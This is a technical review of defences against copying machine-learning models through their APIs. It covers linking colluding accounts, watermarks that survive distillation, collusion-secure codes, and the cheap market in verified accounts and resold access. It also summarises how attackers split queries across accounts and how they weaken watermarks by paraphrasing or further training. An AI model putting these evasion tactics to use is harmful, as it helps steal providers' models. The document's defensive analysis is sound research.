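To detect Sybil accounts, Szyller and colleagues suggest looking at query patterns and IP addresses. They cite earlier research on detecting fake accounts but don't test any of these methods with DAWN. IP addresses are most useful against a careless attacker with many accounts. Firms colluding on an attack would normally have different addresses, and honest customers in the same office may share one.

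FDINET links accounts by the pictures they submit. It relies on the observation that an attacker's queries tend to produce unusual activations in the provider's network, even when the network classifies them confidently. For each class, the provider selects typical training pictures as anchors, using 100 per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for the other tasks. When the network assigns a query to a class, FDINET measures the distance between the query's activations and those of each anchor in that class, at five layers of the network. For CIFAR-10 this gives 500 numbers per query, which Yao and colleagues call the feature distortion index.

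A small neural network then uses these numbers to separate attack queries from ordinary ones. Given 50 queries from an account, it caught between 80% and 100% of Knockoff's queries, depending on the task, and wrongly flagged at most 4.1% of ordinary ones.

To find colluders, FDINET compares the accounts flagged in this first stage in pairs, using a t-test to check whether the average distances differ between the two accounts. If the difference is not significant (a p-value above 0.05), FDINET treats the accounts as colluders. Yao and colleagues simulated a service with 100 accounts, 2 to 20 of them colluding, and reported over 91% accuracy for each of six extraction attacks.

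This figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it covers all 4,950 pairs among the 100 accounts, a detector that never linked any accounts would have scored at least 96%, because at most 190 of the pairs were colluders. The paper's formula suggests that the figure may instead cover only pairs of accounts that the attacker controls. In that case, it measures what share of the true links FDINET found, but not how many false links it made.

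Each simulated account also sent 50,000 queries. At DAWN's original rate for the object classifier, such an account would hold 13 or 14 triggers and could often be identified without linking it to others. If 35 accounts shared 100,000 queries, each would send fewer than 3,000. A t-test detects fewer differences with less data, and FDINET treats the lack of a difference as a sign of collusion, so small accounts would probably produce more false links.

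FDINET also links accounts by the images they submit, regardless of who owns the accounts. It had trouble separating Knockoff from another attack, ActiveThief, when both drew images from the same dataset. Two unrelated attackers who both used ImageNet might well be mistaken for colluders.

### Linking accounts on language-model services

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) also starts from the content of queries, in this case those sent to language models. The detector pools 1,500 incoming prompts, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how much the batch differs from past ordinary traffic. It caught every batch in which at least 25% of the prompts came from an attacker, 93.7% of batches with 10%, and 59% of batches with 5%. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary batches. An alarm means that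 someone is probably extracting the model, but it doesn't identify the accounts, so the provider can't use it to choose which accounts to test together.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried to identify the colluding accounts, using about a million real chatbot messages from the public WildChat collection. Each simulated campaign had 50 accounts, none of which sent more messages than a typical user. The monitor summarised the topics each account asked about, compared them with the previous four weeks of traffic, and looked for a group of accounts that differed from that traffic in a similar way. In 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the monitor caught campaigns based on existing datasets in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, detectors that judged each account alone caught almost none.

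Khilar also tried the batch test of Liu, Guo and Dong on this traffic. The test raised false alarms in 11.6% of cases, although Khilar had set it to allow 1%. Ordinary users' interests change from week to week, so a threshold based on past traffic can soon be out of date.

When Khilar's monitor flagged a group, 94% to 100% of its members were colluders, but the group contained only 12% to 31% of all the colluders, so it is more useful as a starting point for finding the rest. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method could recover 96% to 100% of the campaign, although this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and had ideal thresholds.

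The colluders in the main tests made up at least 14% of the observed accounts. Fifty colluders among 100,000 accounts would make up 0.05%, and Khilar found no usable detector at shares of 2.5% or below. A provider with a million customers would therefore need other evidence to find the first few colluding accounts.

The timing of requests can then help find the rest of the accounts. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses the fact that one program often controls all the accounts in a campaign. The program typically has several workers, and each waits for an answer before sending its next request, often through a different account, so the accounts tend to take turns. Starting from a few known accounts, the method looks for others that are busy when the known ones are idle, that start a request just after a known account's answer ends, or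 that are busy at the same times as the known ones. To choose among these three signs, it temporarily leaves out some known accounts and checks which sign best finds them.

Khilar measured how often a random campaign account ranked above a random unrelated one, where 50% is chance. With a fifth of the accounts known and 20 minutes of traffic from 742 accounts, the score was between 92% and 100% for several types of campaign, and as low as 64% for others. A high score can still leave many mistakes. In an earlier run with three simulated campaigns, if the provider had picked as many of the highest-ranked accounts as each campaign contained, only 29% to 72% of them would have belonged to it.

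The method works just as well on honest customers who run similar software. Khilar included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts, and the ranking identified them perfectly. The timing shows that accounts share machinery, which helps to group them but doesn't show that anyone is copying a model. It isn't clear how well the method would work for an image classifier, which may answer in a few milliseconds and leave little time for requests to overlap.

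Both of Khilar's papers are preprints by a single independent researcher, but they list the predictions that failed (74 of 184 in the query study and 16 of 68 in the timing study).

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a method that does not require linking accounts. The paper considers detectors such as PRADA easy to circumvent for an attacker with hundreds of accounts, so its method instead changes how a model makes its random choices. Each account still receives answers with the same probabilities as before, but the answers given to different accounts depend on one another, so pooling them yields less varied training data than the attacker expects. The method requires a model whose answers are partly random, such as an image or text generator, and does not apply to a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture.

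### How mistakes in linking affect the joint test

A joint test can prove ownership even if the provider links the accounts imperfectly. Suppose the provider finds 25 of the 35 colluders who attacked the object classifier at the original rate, and wrongly adds ten honest accounts that have sent 1,000 pictures each. The colluders in the group will hold about 19 triggers and the honest accounts about three. If the surrogate matches 18 of these 22, the probability of matching at least that many by chance is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰, far below the 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶ required for a million tests.

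Failing to find colluding accounts weakens the proof more than including innocent ones. If the provider found only 12% to 31% of them, as Khilar's monitor did, the colluding accounts it found would hold about three to eight of the 27 triggers. Eight perfect matches would just meet the 2⁻⁶⁴ target if the provider tested only that group, but three would fall far short. The provider would have to add more accounts to the group before testing it, or mark more answers.

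The main concern for account owners is that innocent accounts can be added to the group. In the example with 22 triggers, ten of the 35 accounts in the successful group had nothing to do with the attack. The judge could clear some of them by checking each account's own triggers, which the surrogate would usually fail to match. But an honest account with 1,000 pictures has about a 76% chance of holding no trigger, in which case the watermark can't help clear it.

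Linking accounts by their queries tends to pick out the same honest customers whom the watermark incriminates. In Khilar's study, groups of three or ten accounts that only tested a model on a public set of maths problems set off the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as real distillation did. If an attacker uses the same public test pictures as a researcher, the attacker's surrogate will match the researcher's triggers, and the researcher would probably be linked to the attacker as well. The watermark and the link would seem to confirm each other, although both came from the same pictures. Timing and IP addresses don't depend on which pictures an account sends, so they would be a better check on the watermark here.

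## Watermarks shared by all accounts, and codes designed against collusion

Larger watermarks and joint tests both try to make up for how splitting queries across accounts weakens DAWN. Some other designs avoid most of this problem because they don't tie the evidence to accounts. These designs mainly suit language models, which can carry a mark in their choice of words, whereas DAWN can mark a classifier's answer only by making it wrong.

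### One secret key for everybody's text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a way to mark the text as the model writes it:

1. The preceding tokens and a secret key determine a random split of the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list".
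2. The model adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token and then draws as usual.
3. To test a text, anyone with the key rebuilds the list for each position and counts the green tokens.

If the next token has a 25% chance of being green, a bonus of 3 raises that chance to 87%. If the model is 99.9% sure of a red token, the same bonus raises the chance of a green one only to about 2%. The watermark is therefore weak in text that leaves little choice of words.

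Unmarked text should contain green tokens in proportion to γ, the green list's share of the vocabulary. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the test calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds expectations. If γ is a quarter, 100 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 25 green ones. A text with 43 scores just over 4, and unmarked text scores above 4 only about three times in 100,000.

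Anthropic uses a shared mark of this kind. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), the company introduced it to comply with European Union transparency rules, starting with models launched after 2 August 2026, and applies it worldwide. It has since begun adding the mark to older models. Anthropic states that the watermark contains no identifying information and that nobody can trace it to a person, an organisation or a chat. The company hasn't disclosed the mark's settings. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), an outside audit conducted without the key, was inconclusive.

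### How the mark passes into a copy

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained on watermarked text inherits the watermark in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. Suppose the key puts "result" on the green list after the words "as a", and "consequence" on the red list. The provider's model will write "as a result" unusually often, and so will a copy trained on its answers. One such bias proves nothing, but the key creates a separate one for every pair of preceding tokens, and nothing would lead an unrelated model to share thousands of them.

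In the main experiment, a Llama 2 chat model wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The green list held a quarter of the vocabulary, the bonus was 3, and each list depended on the two preceding tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned an older model, Llama 1, on mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the pairs were marked. The copy's average score on four benchmarks was 15.8 with unmarked text and 15.7 with marked text, so an attacker would not have noticed a difference in performance.

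The ordinary test works badly on the copy's output because the copy shows the mark only after token pairs that appeared in its training text. Sander and colleagues therefore focus on those pairs. If they have the copy's parameters, they feed it marked text and check which token it predicts at each position. If they have only API access, they send it similar prompts and score only the tokens that follow pairs common in the provider's marked text.

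They count each combination of tokens once and, in the API test, ignore pairs that already appear in the prompt. Ignoring these pairs is essential because the prompts are marked and a model tends to repeat their wording. Without this precaution, models that had never trained on marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. The p-value is the probability that a model not trained on the provider's text would score as high, so this result would have looked like near-certain evidence against an innocent developer. With the precaution, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

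The results depended on how much of the training text carried the mark, and on whether the provider had records of the text that the attacker collected:

| Access to the copy | Records of the attacker's text | Marked share of training text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| API only | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Parameters | No | 10% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Parameters | No | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
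| API only | No | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

### Why the number of accounts doesn't matter

Sander and colleagues consider the case without records the most realistic, because an attacker may have no identifiable account or may hide by using other people's. The number of accounts does not affect the test, because the same key marks every answer. The copied model learns the same patterns whether one account collects 100,000 answers or 1,000 accounts collect 100 each.

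With a shared key, the provider also runs one test for each suspect model instead of one for each of a million accounts. It can therefore meet the target that Szyller and colleagues set for DAWN with a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ instead of 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶. Only the first result in the table certainly meets this threshold. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ is far weaker evidence. A provider that tested 1,000 innocent models at that level would have about a 1% chance of accusing at least one.

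The provider may be able to strengthen a weak result by asking the copy more questions, which is impossible with DAWN once the judge has used all the triggers. However, Sander and colleagues found that the p-values eventually level off.

Knowing roughly which accounts took part still helps. In another test, 5% of the training text was watermarked and the researchers had access to the copy's parameters. When only 0.1% of the text they tested with came from the copy's training set, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁶. When 10% came from it, the average was below 10⁻³⁰. With this kind of watermark, a provider that suspects 1,000 accounts, of which only 100 took part, could therefore get a very strong result from their combined records without identifying which 100.

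The provider can't name an account, however, because every customer's text contains the same watermark. A low p-value shows only that the copy learned from some of the provider's text. The p-value could also be low if the provider tested the copy with an honest customer's records, since those records would contain many of the same token pairs as the attacker's.

The result doesn't show that the copy's developer used the API, because marked text also ends up on websites and in data sets written by freelancers who use a chatbot for their work. Axios points out that press officers could mark a release they wrote themselves if they use Claude only to tidy it. A developer might collect such text without knowing where it came from. Innocent contamination would have to be fairly heavy for the test to detect it, however. Even with access to the copy's parameters, the test needed about 5% marked text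 to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁵ without records.

### Newer tests of survival through distillation

Whether the mark survives depends heavily on the window, the number of preceding tokens that determine the green list. With only API access and fully watermarked training text, Sander and colleagues found an average p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a window of one token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Longer token sequences rarely recur in the training text, so the copy has fewer chances to learn what follows them.

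In *TextSeal* (2026), three text watermarks with three-token windows all passed into models distilled on the marked answers. One was SynthID, the basis for Anthropic's mark. The test used the distilled models' parameters, which a company that has copied a model is unlikely to hand over.

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar et al., 2026) studies the harder case, in which the provider has only API access to the suspect model. The provider calculates how training on a set of answers would change the parameters of a small, fixed language model. It does this for the suspect's answers, for its own answers under the real key, and for its own answers under each of 999 decoy keys that it never used in public. It then removes the changes that unmarked models also tend to produce, and ranks the keys by how closely the direction of the remaining change matches the suspect's. If the real key ranks first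 among the 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

The researchers distilled 1,200 copies from one marked model, using 24 different starting models and 1,900 mathematical answers for each copy. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of copies detected was:

| Window | New test | API test of Sander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 79% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 66% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 45% | 1.3% |

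The new test is a clear improvement, but it has practical limits. With a window of three, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training answers carried the mark, and it needed about 75% to detect more than nine copies in ten. The test questions also have to match the subject the copy was trained on, since copies distilled on mathematics were almost undetectable with programming questions. A p-value of 0.001 is modest evidence, especially if a provider tests many models. Reaching a p-value of one in a million would take a million keys and, at 512 answers per key, more than 500 million answers from the provider's own model.

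An attacker can also hide the mark by continuing to train the copy on unmarked text. In one experiment with a window of one token, training on general reasoning text reduced detection to 3% at a threshold that allows 5% false positives, while the copy's mathematical accuracy rose by about five percentage points. The mark was still present in the parameters, and a test that used them together with the attacker's own training data caught 92% of the copies at the same threshold. Sander and colleagues had similarly found that further training on human text weakened the p-value of a test on the parameters from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

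Paraphrasing the answers before training may remove watermarks more thoroughly. Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, cite evidence that it can remove marks based on word choice while preserving the knowledge in the answers. They propose marking a model's behaviour in conversation instead. Across 63 distilled copies, the behaviour transferred with a relative fidelity of 89% for copies built on Gemma, 81% for OLMo and 45% for Qwen.

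Other researchers try to make the mark easier to learn. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a small stand-in for the attacker's model to predict which green tokens a copy is likely to pick up, and give those the largest bonus. On school mathematics problems, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same accuracy for the provider's model. Neither figure would justify an accusation, but the researchers use a deliberately cautious formula,

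p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²),

where g is the share of green tokens that the copy chooses in n different contexts. If a copy chose green tokens 30% of the time instead of 25%, about 920 contexts would give a p-value of 0.01, and 8,900 would meet the 2⁻⁶⁴ target. The provider can write the test questions itself, so the weak figures don't rule out a strong proof. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, mark the model's written reasoning by having a language model rewrite it, and report reliable detection in copies with almost no false alarms.

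### A separate key for each account

A provider that wants to identify the colluding accounts could give each account its own key. This is more practical for text than for a classifier, because a language model often answers the same prompt differently each time, even without a watermark. Two colluders who compare their answers therefore can't tell which differences come from the watermark.

But separate keys bring back the dilution that a shared key avoids. If k accounts supply equal parts of the training text, each key marks only 1/k of it. Sander and colleagues tested a similar dilution, although they used one key and left the rest of the text unmarked. With records of the attacker's text, they obtained a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ through the API when only 1% of the text was watermarked. A provider that stores its answers has such records for every account, so it might be able to identify each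 of 100 colluders. If it tested a million accounts at that threshold, it should expect only about 0.0001 false matches.

That is several times the number of colluders DAWN can tolerate at a 1% watermark rate, and honest customers receive no deliberate errors. But this assumes that the copy learned only from the provider's text. If nine tenths of the training text came from elsewhere, the same reasoning would cover ten accounts. The many other keys in the mixture might also make each account's habits harder to detect, which the experiment didn't test. Each API test takes roughly 10,000 queries, so testing a million accounts would take about ten billion. The provider would need to narrow down the suspects first or obtain the copy's parameters.

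### Codes that withstand comparison

Collusion-secure codes arrange the marks so that any mixture of copies can still be traced to at least one colluder, as when several reviewers splice their copies of a film together.

The basic code of Boneh and Shaw shows how this works. Suppose a distributor makes two versions, 0 and 1, of each of 30 scenes, and secretly sorts the scenes into three groups of ten:

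| Reviewer | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| David | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana and Carla compare their copies and find that 20 scenes differ. These are the scenes in groups A and B, but Ana and Carla don't know which scene belongs to which group. If they choose at random between their two versions of each scene, the leaked film will contain version 1 of about five scenes in group A, about five in group B and all ten in group C.

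Only Ana received version 1 in group A, so its appearance there proves that she took part. Ben's copy is the only one in which groups A and B differ. In the leak, version 1 appears equally often in both groups, so there is no evidence against him. Carla's copy is the only one in which groups B and C differ, and the leak has version 1 in five scenes of group B and ten of group C. If she were innocent, the colluders couldn't have told these two groups apart, and the chance of all five zeros landing in group B would be only 1.6%. With 20 scenes in each group, that chance falls to about 0.02%.

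This simple code needs nearly as many groups as there are users, so it is impractical for a million accounts. Tardos later devised a much shorter code, in which the distributor chooses every user's marks at random, with different odds at each position, and then scores each user by how well their marks match the leak. If there are c colluders, each contributes about 1/c of the leak's marks. Over L positions, a colluder's score therefore rises in proportion to L/c, while an innocent user's score varies by chance in proportion to √L. For the colluder to stand out, L/c must be well above √L, so L must be well above c². The required length also grows with the logarithm of the number of users, but this matters much less.

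Under DAWN's rule for k, going from one colluder to 35 takes 35 times as many triggers, while a code whose length grows with the square of the number of colluders needs about 1,200 times as many positions. DAWN's requirement grows more slowly because its colluders each bring different triggers and can't weaken one another's, whereas a collusion-secure code has to withstand people who compare and mix their copies.

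### Tracing text to one of many users

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, by Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, applies such codes to language models. The provider gives each account a codeword of L bits and creates two secret keys for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1. An account whose codeword begins 101 gets text marked with the "1" key for the first bit, the "0" key for the second and the "1" key for the third. Someone who tests a long enough text can find which key of each pair was used, and so read the codeword. If several users combine their answers, the tester recovers a mixture of their codewords, and the code's design makes it possible to identify at least one of the users from that mixture.

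The scheme needs only 2L keys. If every user had a separate key, the tester would have to try them all, and the researchers mention ChatGPT's reported 180 million monthly users as a reason to avoid that. The tester can still tell from a short passage that the provider's model wrote it, as with a shared key, and can also identify the account from a longer one.

The amount of text needed grows in proportion to c² × log²(c) × log(n), for c colluders among n users. Taken at face value, identifying one of 35 colluders takes about 8,000 times as much text as identifying one of two, while increasing the number of users from a million to a billion takes only 1.5 times as much. A large group of colluders would make it infeasible to trace a legal brief or a scam message, but a distillation campaign collects enormous amounts of text, so the scaling alone wouldn't rule out tracing one.

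The more serious obstacle is that the scheme traces text rather than trained models. Its guarantee applies when a document closely resembles enough passages written by the provider's model. A distilled copy writes new sentences, which needn't resemble any of those passages. The copy might still learn some of the patterns that the keys create, as it does with a shared key, but every codeword bit would have to survive training on text from a mixture of accounts, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

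### Answers that don't fit together

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, by Dubiński and colleagues, protects encoders by degrading the stolen copy instead of proving where it came from. The API sorts each account's outputs into 4,096 buckets, with similar outputs in the same bucket, and adds noise that grows steeply as the account fills more of them. An honest customer with a single task fills less than 30% of the buckets with 50,000 queries. Varied pictures from ImageNet, which an attacker would use, fill about 80% with 100,000 queries.

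B4B transforms each account's outputs differently, such as by shuffling the numbers or padding them with constants, to stop an attacker from keeping the noise low by using several accounts. In the test with several accounts, the attacker used the first 10,000 queries from each to learn to convert between the accounts' outputs.

The researchers measured how accurately a simple classifier could sort CIFAR-10 images using either the original encoder or a stolen one. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

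| User | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customer, no defence | whole dataset | 90.4% |
| Honest customer, with B4B | whole dataset | 90.2% |
| Attacker, one account, no defence | 100,000 | 68.1% |
| Attacker, one account, with B4B | 100,000 | 12.0% |
| Attacker, two accounts, with B4B | 2 × 50,000 | 39.6% |
| Attacker, four accounts, with B4B | 4 × 25,000 | 34.0% |
| Attacker, six accounts, with B4B | 6 × 16,700 | 26.6% |

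Splitting queries across accounts helps the attacker at first, as a second account more than triples accuracy. Further accounts make the copy worse, because the conversions use up queries and introduce errors. The researchers say that ten accounts would leave no usable data. This holds for a total of 100,000 queries, but an attacker who could send 50,000 from each of the ten accounts would have 400,000 left after the conversions. The protection also varies by task. On pictures of clothing, encoders stolen with three to six accounts still reached 70% to 73% accuracy, compared with 89% with no defence.

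Honest customers lose very little accuracy, although the transformation that was hardest to undo, turning the outputs into zeros and ones, lowered their accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 percentage points.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What it can prove | Whom it can name | Effect of more accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, with a separate test for each account | That a model learned from a particular account's answers | Every account with enough triggers | The total number of triggers needed grows in proportion |
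| Text watermark with one key | That a model learned from the provider's text, however it obtained it | Nobody | None |
| Text watermark with a key for each account | That a model learned from a particular account's text | Every account that supplied enough of the training text | Each key marks a smaller share; about 100 equal accounts may be feasible with records |
| Text watermark with a collusion-secure code | That a text came from the provider's model | At least one colluder, but only for text | The text needed grows slightly faster than the square of the number of colluders |
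| Outputs transformed for each account (B4B) | Nothing, since it aims to spoil the copy | Nobody | A second account helps the attacker; more make the copy worse if the total number of queries is fixed |

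## What it costs to require authenticated or paid accounts

A larger watermark works only against a limited number of colluding accounts. Szyller and colleagues assume that real colluders will number "a few tens", but one person could break that assumption with hundreds of Sybil accounts. They therefore want providers to require something at registration that is hard to obtain in bulk, such as a verified phone number or a credit card. They don't estimate what this would cost an attacker. Market prices suggest that a phone check adds between a few cents and about five dollars per account, which is too little to stop a determined thief.

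### Why a provider has to check identities

The term "Sybil" comes from a paper about peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work without a central operator. Such a system might store a file on five computers in case one of them is faulty or hostile. This precaution fails if the five computers are actually one machine using five identities.

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, argued that without a central authority, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. Participants could test each newcomer's resources, for instance by setting a calculation that takes an ordinary computer a minute. These tests work only if everyone has similar resources and takes them at the same time. Someone with ten times the computing power can pass as ten newcomers, and someone who takes the tests one after another can pass as any number.

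An API provider is in a better position because it is a central authority and nobody can query the model without an account, but it still has to work out which accounts belong to the same person. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must give each entity exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this. Phone numbers and credit cards are imperfect substitutes because one person can have several of each.

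Even a perfect identity check would only force a lone attacker to recruit a real person for every account. It wouldn't stop five firms from colluding under their real names.

### The attacker's bill

The rule for the number of colluders that DAWN can tolerate also gives the number of accounts an attacker needs. To keep the average account below the minimum watermark, the attacker must have more than r_w × N / |T_min| accounts. If an account costs c and a query costs p, the attack costs about

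c × r_w × N / |T_min| + p × N.

The minimum is 36 accounts for the object classifier at a watermark rate of 0.945%. The 100,000 queries cost $50 at Google's 2016 price, regardless of how many accounts send them.

The attacker's total cost for accounts is roughly proportional to the watermark rate times the price per account. At $1 per account, 36 accounts cost $36. If the provider doubles the watermark rate, the attacker needs 71 accounts. If the account price doubles too, those accounts cost $142, about four times as much, while the queries still cost $50. A provider can therefore substitute one measure for the other. If accounts cost ten times as much, the provider can use a tenth of the watermark rate and the attacker still pays roughly the same for accounts, while honest customers receive a tenth as many wrong answers.

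If an attacker used 36 accounts, a judge who adjusts the pass mark would still identify nearly all of them. With 100 accounts, about 26 would still meet the target. If the surrogate repeats 93.5% of the wrong answers and the judge tests each account separately, the attacker would need about 320 accounts for a 95% chance that none met the target. A joint test could still prove the theft, because it would need about 600 triggers for an unknown group of that size and the attacker collects 945.

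| Price of one account | 2 accounts (minimum at a 0.027% rate) | 36 accounts (minimum at 0.945%) | 320 accounts (to escape separate tests at 0.945%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.20 | $3.60 | $32 |
| $1 | $2 | $36 | $320 |
| $10 | $20 | $360 | $3,200 |
| $100 | $200 | $3,600 | $32,000 |

Whether these sums deter anyone depends on what the copy is worth. For CIFAR-10, an attacker mainly saves the cost of labelling the pictures, which Shafran and colleagues put at $2,000 or more. At a 1% watermark rate, an attacker copying the large CIFAR-10 network needs ten accounts to keep the average below the minimum. After paying $50 for queries, the attacker would still save money unless each account cost more than $195. If the copy were worth a million dollars, an attacker who needed 320 accounts would still profit unless each one cost over $3,000.

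### What a phone-verified account costs

For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), researchers from Google and elsewhere studied the black market in Google accounts for ten months and bought 4,695 of them. In a talk on this research, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues gave prices of $85 to $500 per 1,000 phone-verified accounts, or about 9 to 50 cents each. Accounts with a phone check cost 10 to 100 times as much as those without one, which sold for less than a cent each. At those prices, 36 phone-verified accounts would have cost between $3 and $18.

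Google disabled 68% of the first batch of purchased accounts within a month. Such removals raise the price of a lasting account but don't help much against extraction. If 36 accounts share 100,000 queries, each sends about 2,800, which takes less than an hour at one query per second. To stop the extraction, the provider would have to disable the accounts almost immediately.

The study also shows that a provider can influence the price. The price of accounts fell by 30% to 40% while merchants were using free internet phone numbers, and returned to its earlier level after Google blocked or restricted those numbers. Merchants adapted by moving away from one phone carrier, whose share of the numbers used for purchased accounts fell from 80% to 12%.

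More recent prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced. It tracks what sellers charge to receive a verification text message for a new account, in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025. They imply these bills for the object classifier:

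| Country of the phone number | Price per verification | 36 accounts | 320 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $177 | $1,578 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $117 | $1,037 |
| United States | $0.26 | $9.36 | $83 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $3.60 | $32 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $2.88 | $26 |

If the provider accepts numbers from any of these countries, the attacker can buy the cheapest ones. With British numbers, even 320 accounts cost less than the queries. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial".

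Prices are low partly because a seller can use one SIM card to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. They are higher in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and the rules require photo ID, so regulating SIM cards may raise c more than any single provider can. In April 2025 the United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that sellers use to verify accounts, but the British price in the table is based mostly on earlier data.

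These averages understate the cost on platforms that check numbers carefully. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time, while another's worked over 90%. If the buyer has to pay for failures too, a success rate of 21% raises a price of 26 cents to about $1.24 per successful verification. Much of the difference came from whether the seller used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which platforms can often recognise and block.

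A buyer can also pay for a finished account instead of a text message. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes one shop that advertised verified accounts on 11 platforms for $2.10 to $40 each. At those prices, 36 accounts would cost $76 to $1,440, although an advertised price doesn't show that the accounts work.

### Free credit, stolen cards and resold access

Free credit for new accounts can partly offset the price of the phone number an attacker needs for each one, or even exceed it. Anthropic has offered $5 of credit to new API accounts, and *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that resellers register accounts in bulk to collect it. If the object classifier's provider made the same offer, 36 accounts would come with $180 of credit, more than three times the cost of the queries. According to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens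 on underground forums*, the security company Okta found sellers using sign-up bonuses and start-up credits in the same way.

Requiring a credit card does little to stop people who use stolen ones. Qian writes that resellers get accounts opened with stolen cards at effectively no cost, though it is hard to tell what share of the market these accounts make up.

Resellers may be a bigger problem for DAWN than cheap phone numbers, because their customers don't need accounts. A reseller passes customers' queries to the provider through its own pool of accounts. Qian describes a large market of this kind in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, with prices usually 70% to 90% below the official ones. At that discount, an attacker would pay $5 to $15 for the $50 of queries and nothing separately for accounts.

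Resale also weakens the watermark test. Suppose an attacker sends all 100,000 pictures through a reseller whose account handles a million queries. At the object classifier's original rate, that account holds about 270 triggers, of which only 27 came from the attacker. The surrogate will repeat about 26 of the 270 wrong answers, one of them by chance. That is far below the 50% needed to pass the test, even though the attacker didn't split the queries. A judge who adjusted the pass mark would need 25 matches out of 270, which the account would reach somewhat more than half the time. Even then, the watermark would identify the reseller and not the attacker. If the reseller also rotates accounts, as Qian says resellers do, it splits the attack at no extra cost to the attacker.

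An attacker who buys cheap access through a reseller may get answers from a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three resellers of access to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Of the 24 model connections checked, 11 failed a test of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the resellers. An attacker who trained on such answers would get a poor copy, or a copy of another company's model. But the attacker could compare a few hundred answers with those from an official account before buying more.

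Someone could also train a copy without sending any queries. A reseller sees every question and answer that passes through its servers and can sell the records as training data. Qian cites Chinese developers who believe some resellers make most of their money this way, though Qian could not verify this. If they are right, a copy could contain triggers from thousands of accounts whose users never intended to copy anything.

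### What AI providers require

Checking government ID should raise the price of an account much more than checking a phone number. OpenAI announced an ID check for organisations in April 2025. Singh (2025) reported in Business Standard that one person's ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. At that rate, one person would need almost nine years to verify 36 organisations.

OpenAI has since tightened the limit. Under its *API Organization Verification* rules as of October 2026, an individual can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access after further attempts. The applicant must show an original, physical ID and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI can also ask a business for its registration or tax number and check this against official records. This is close to the condition in Douceur's argument, one identity for each entity, but it applies only to certain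 models, features and programmes. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already have, so an attacker who wants to copy an unrestricted model can avoid the check.

Anthropic also checks identity selectively. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, it may ask for a physical ID and a live selfie when a customer wants certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity checks. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. According to Qian, opening an account already requires a phone number and a credit card with a matching billing address.

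Google relies more on phone numbers and payment. It limits how many accounts one phone number can create, according to *Verify your account*. In a developer forum thread called *403 PERMISSION_DENIED*, Google told a customer whose free access had stopped working to attach a billing account, verify a phone number and turn on two-step login. Google also makes some new Gemini API customers prepay at least $10.

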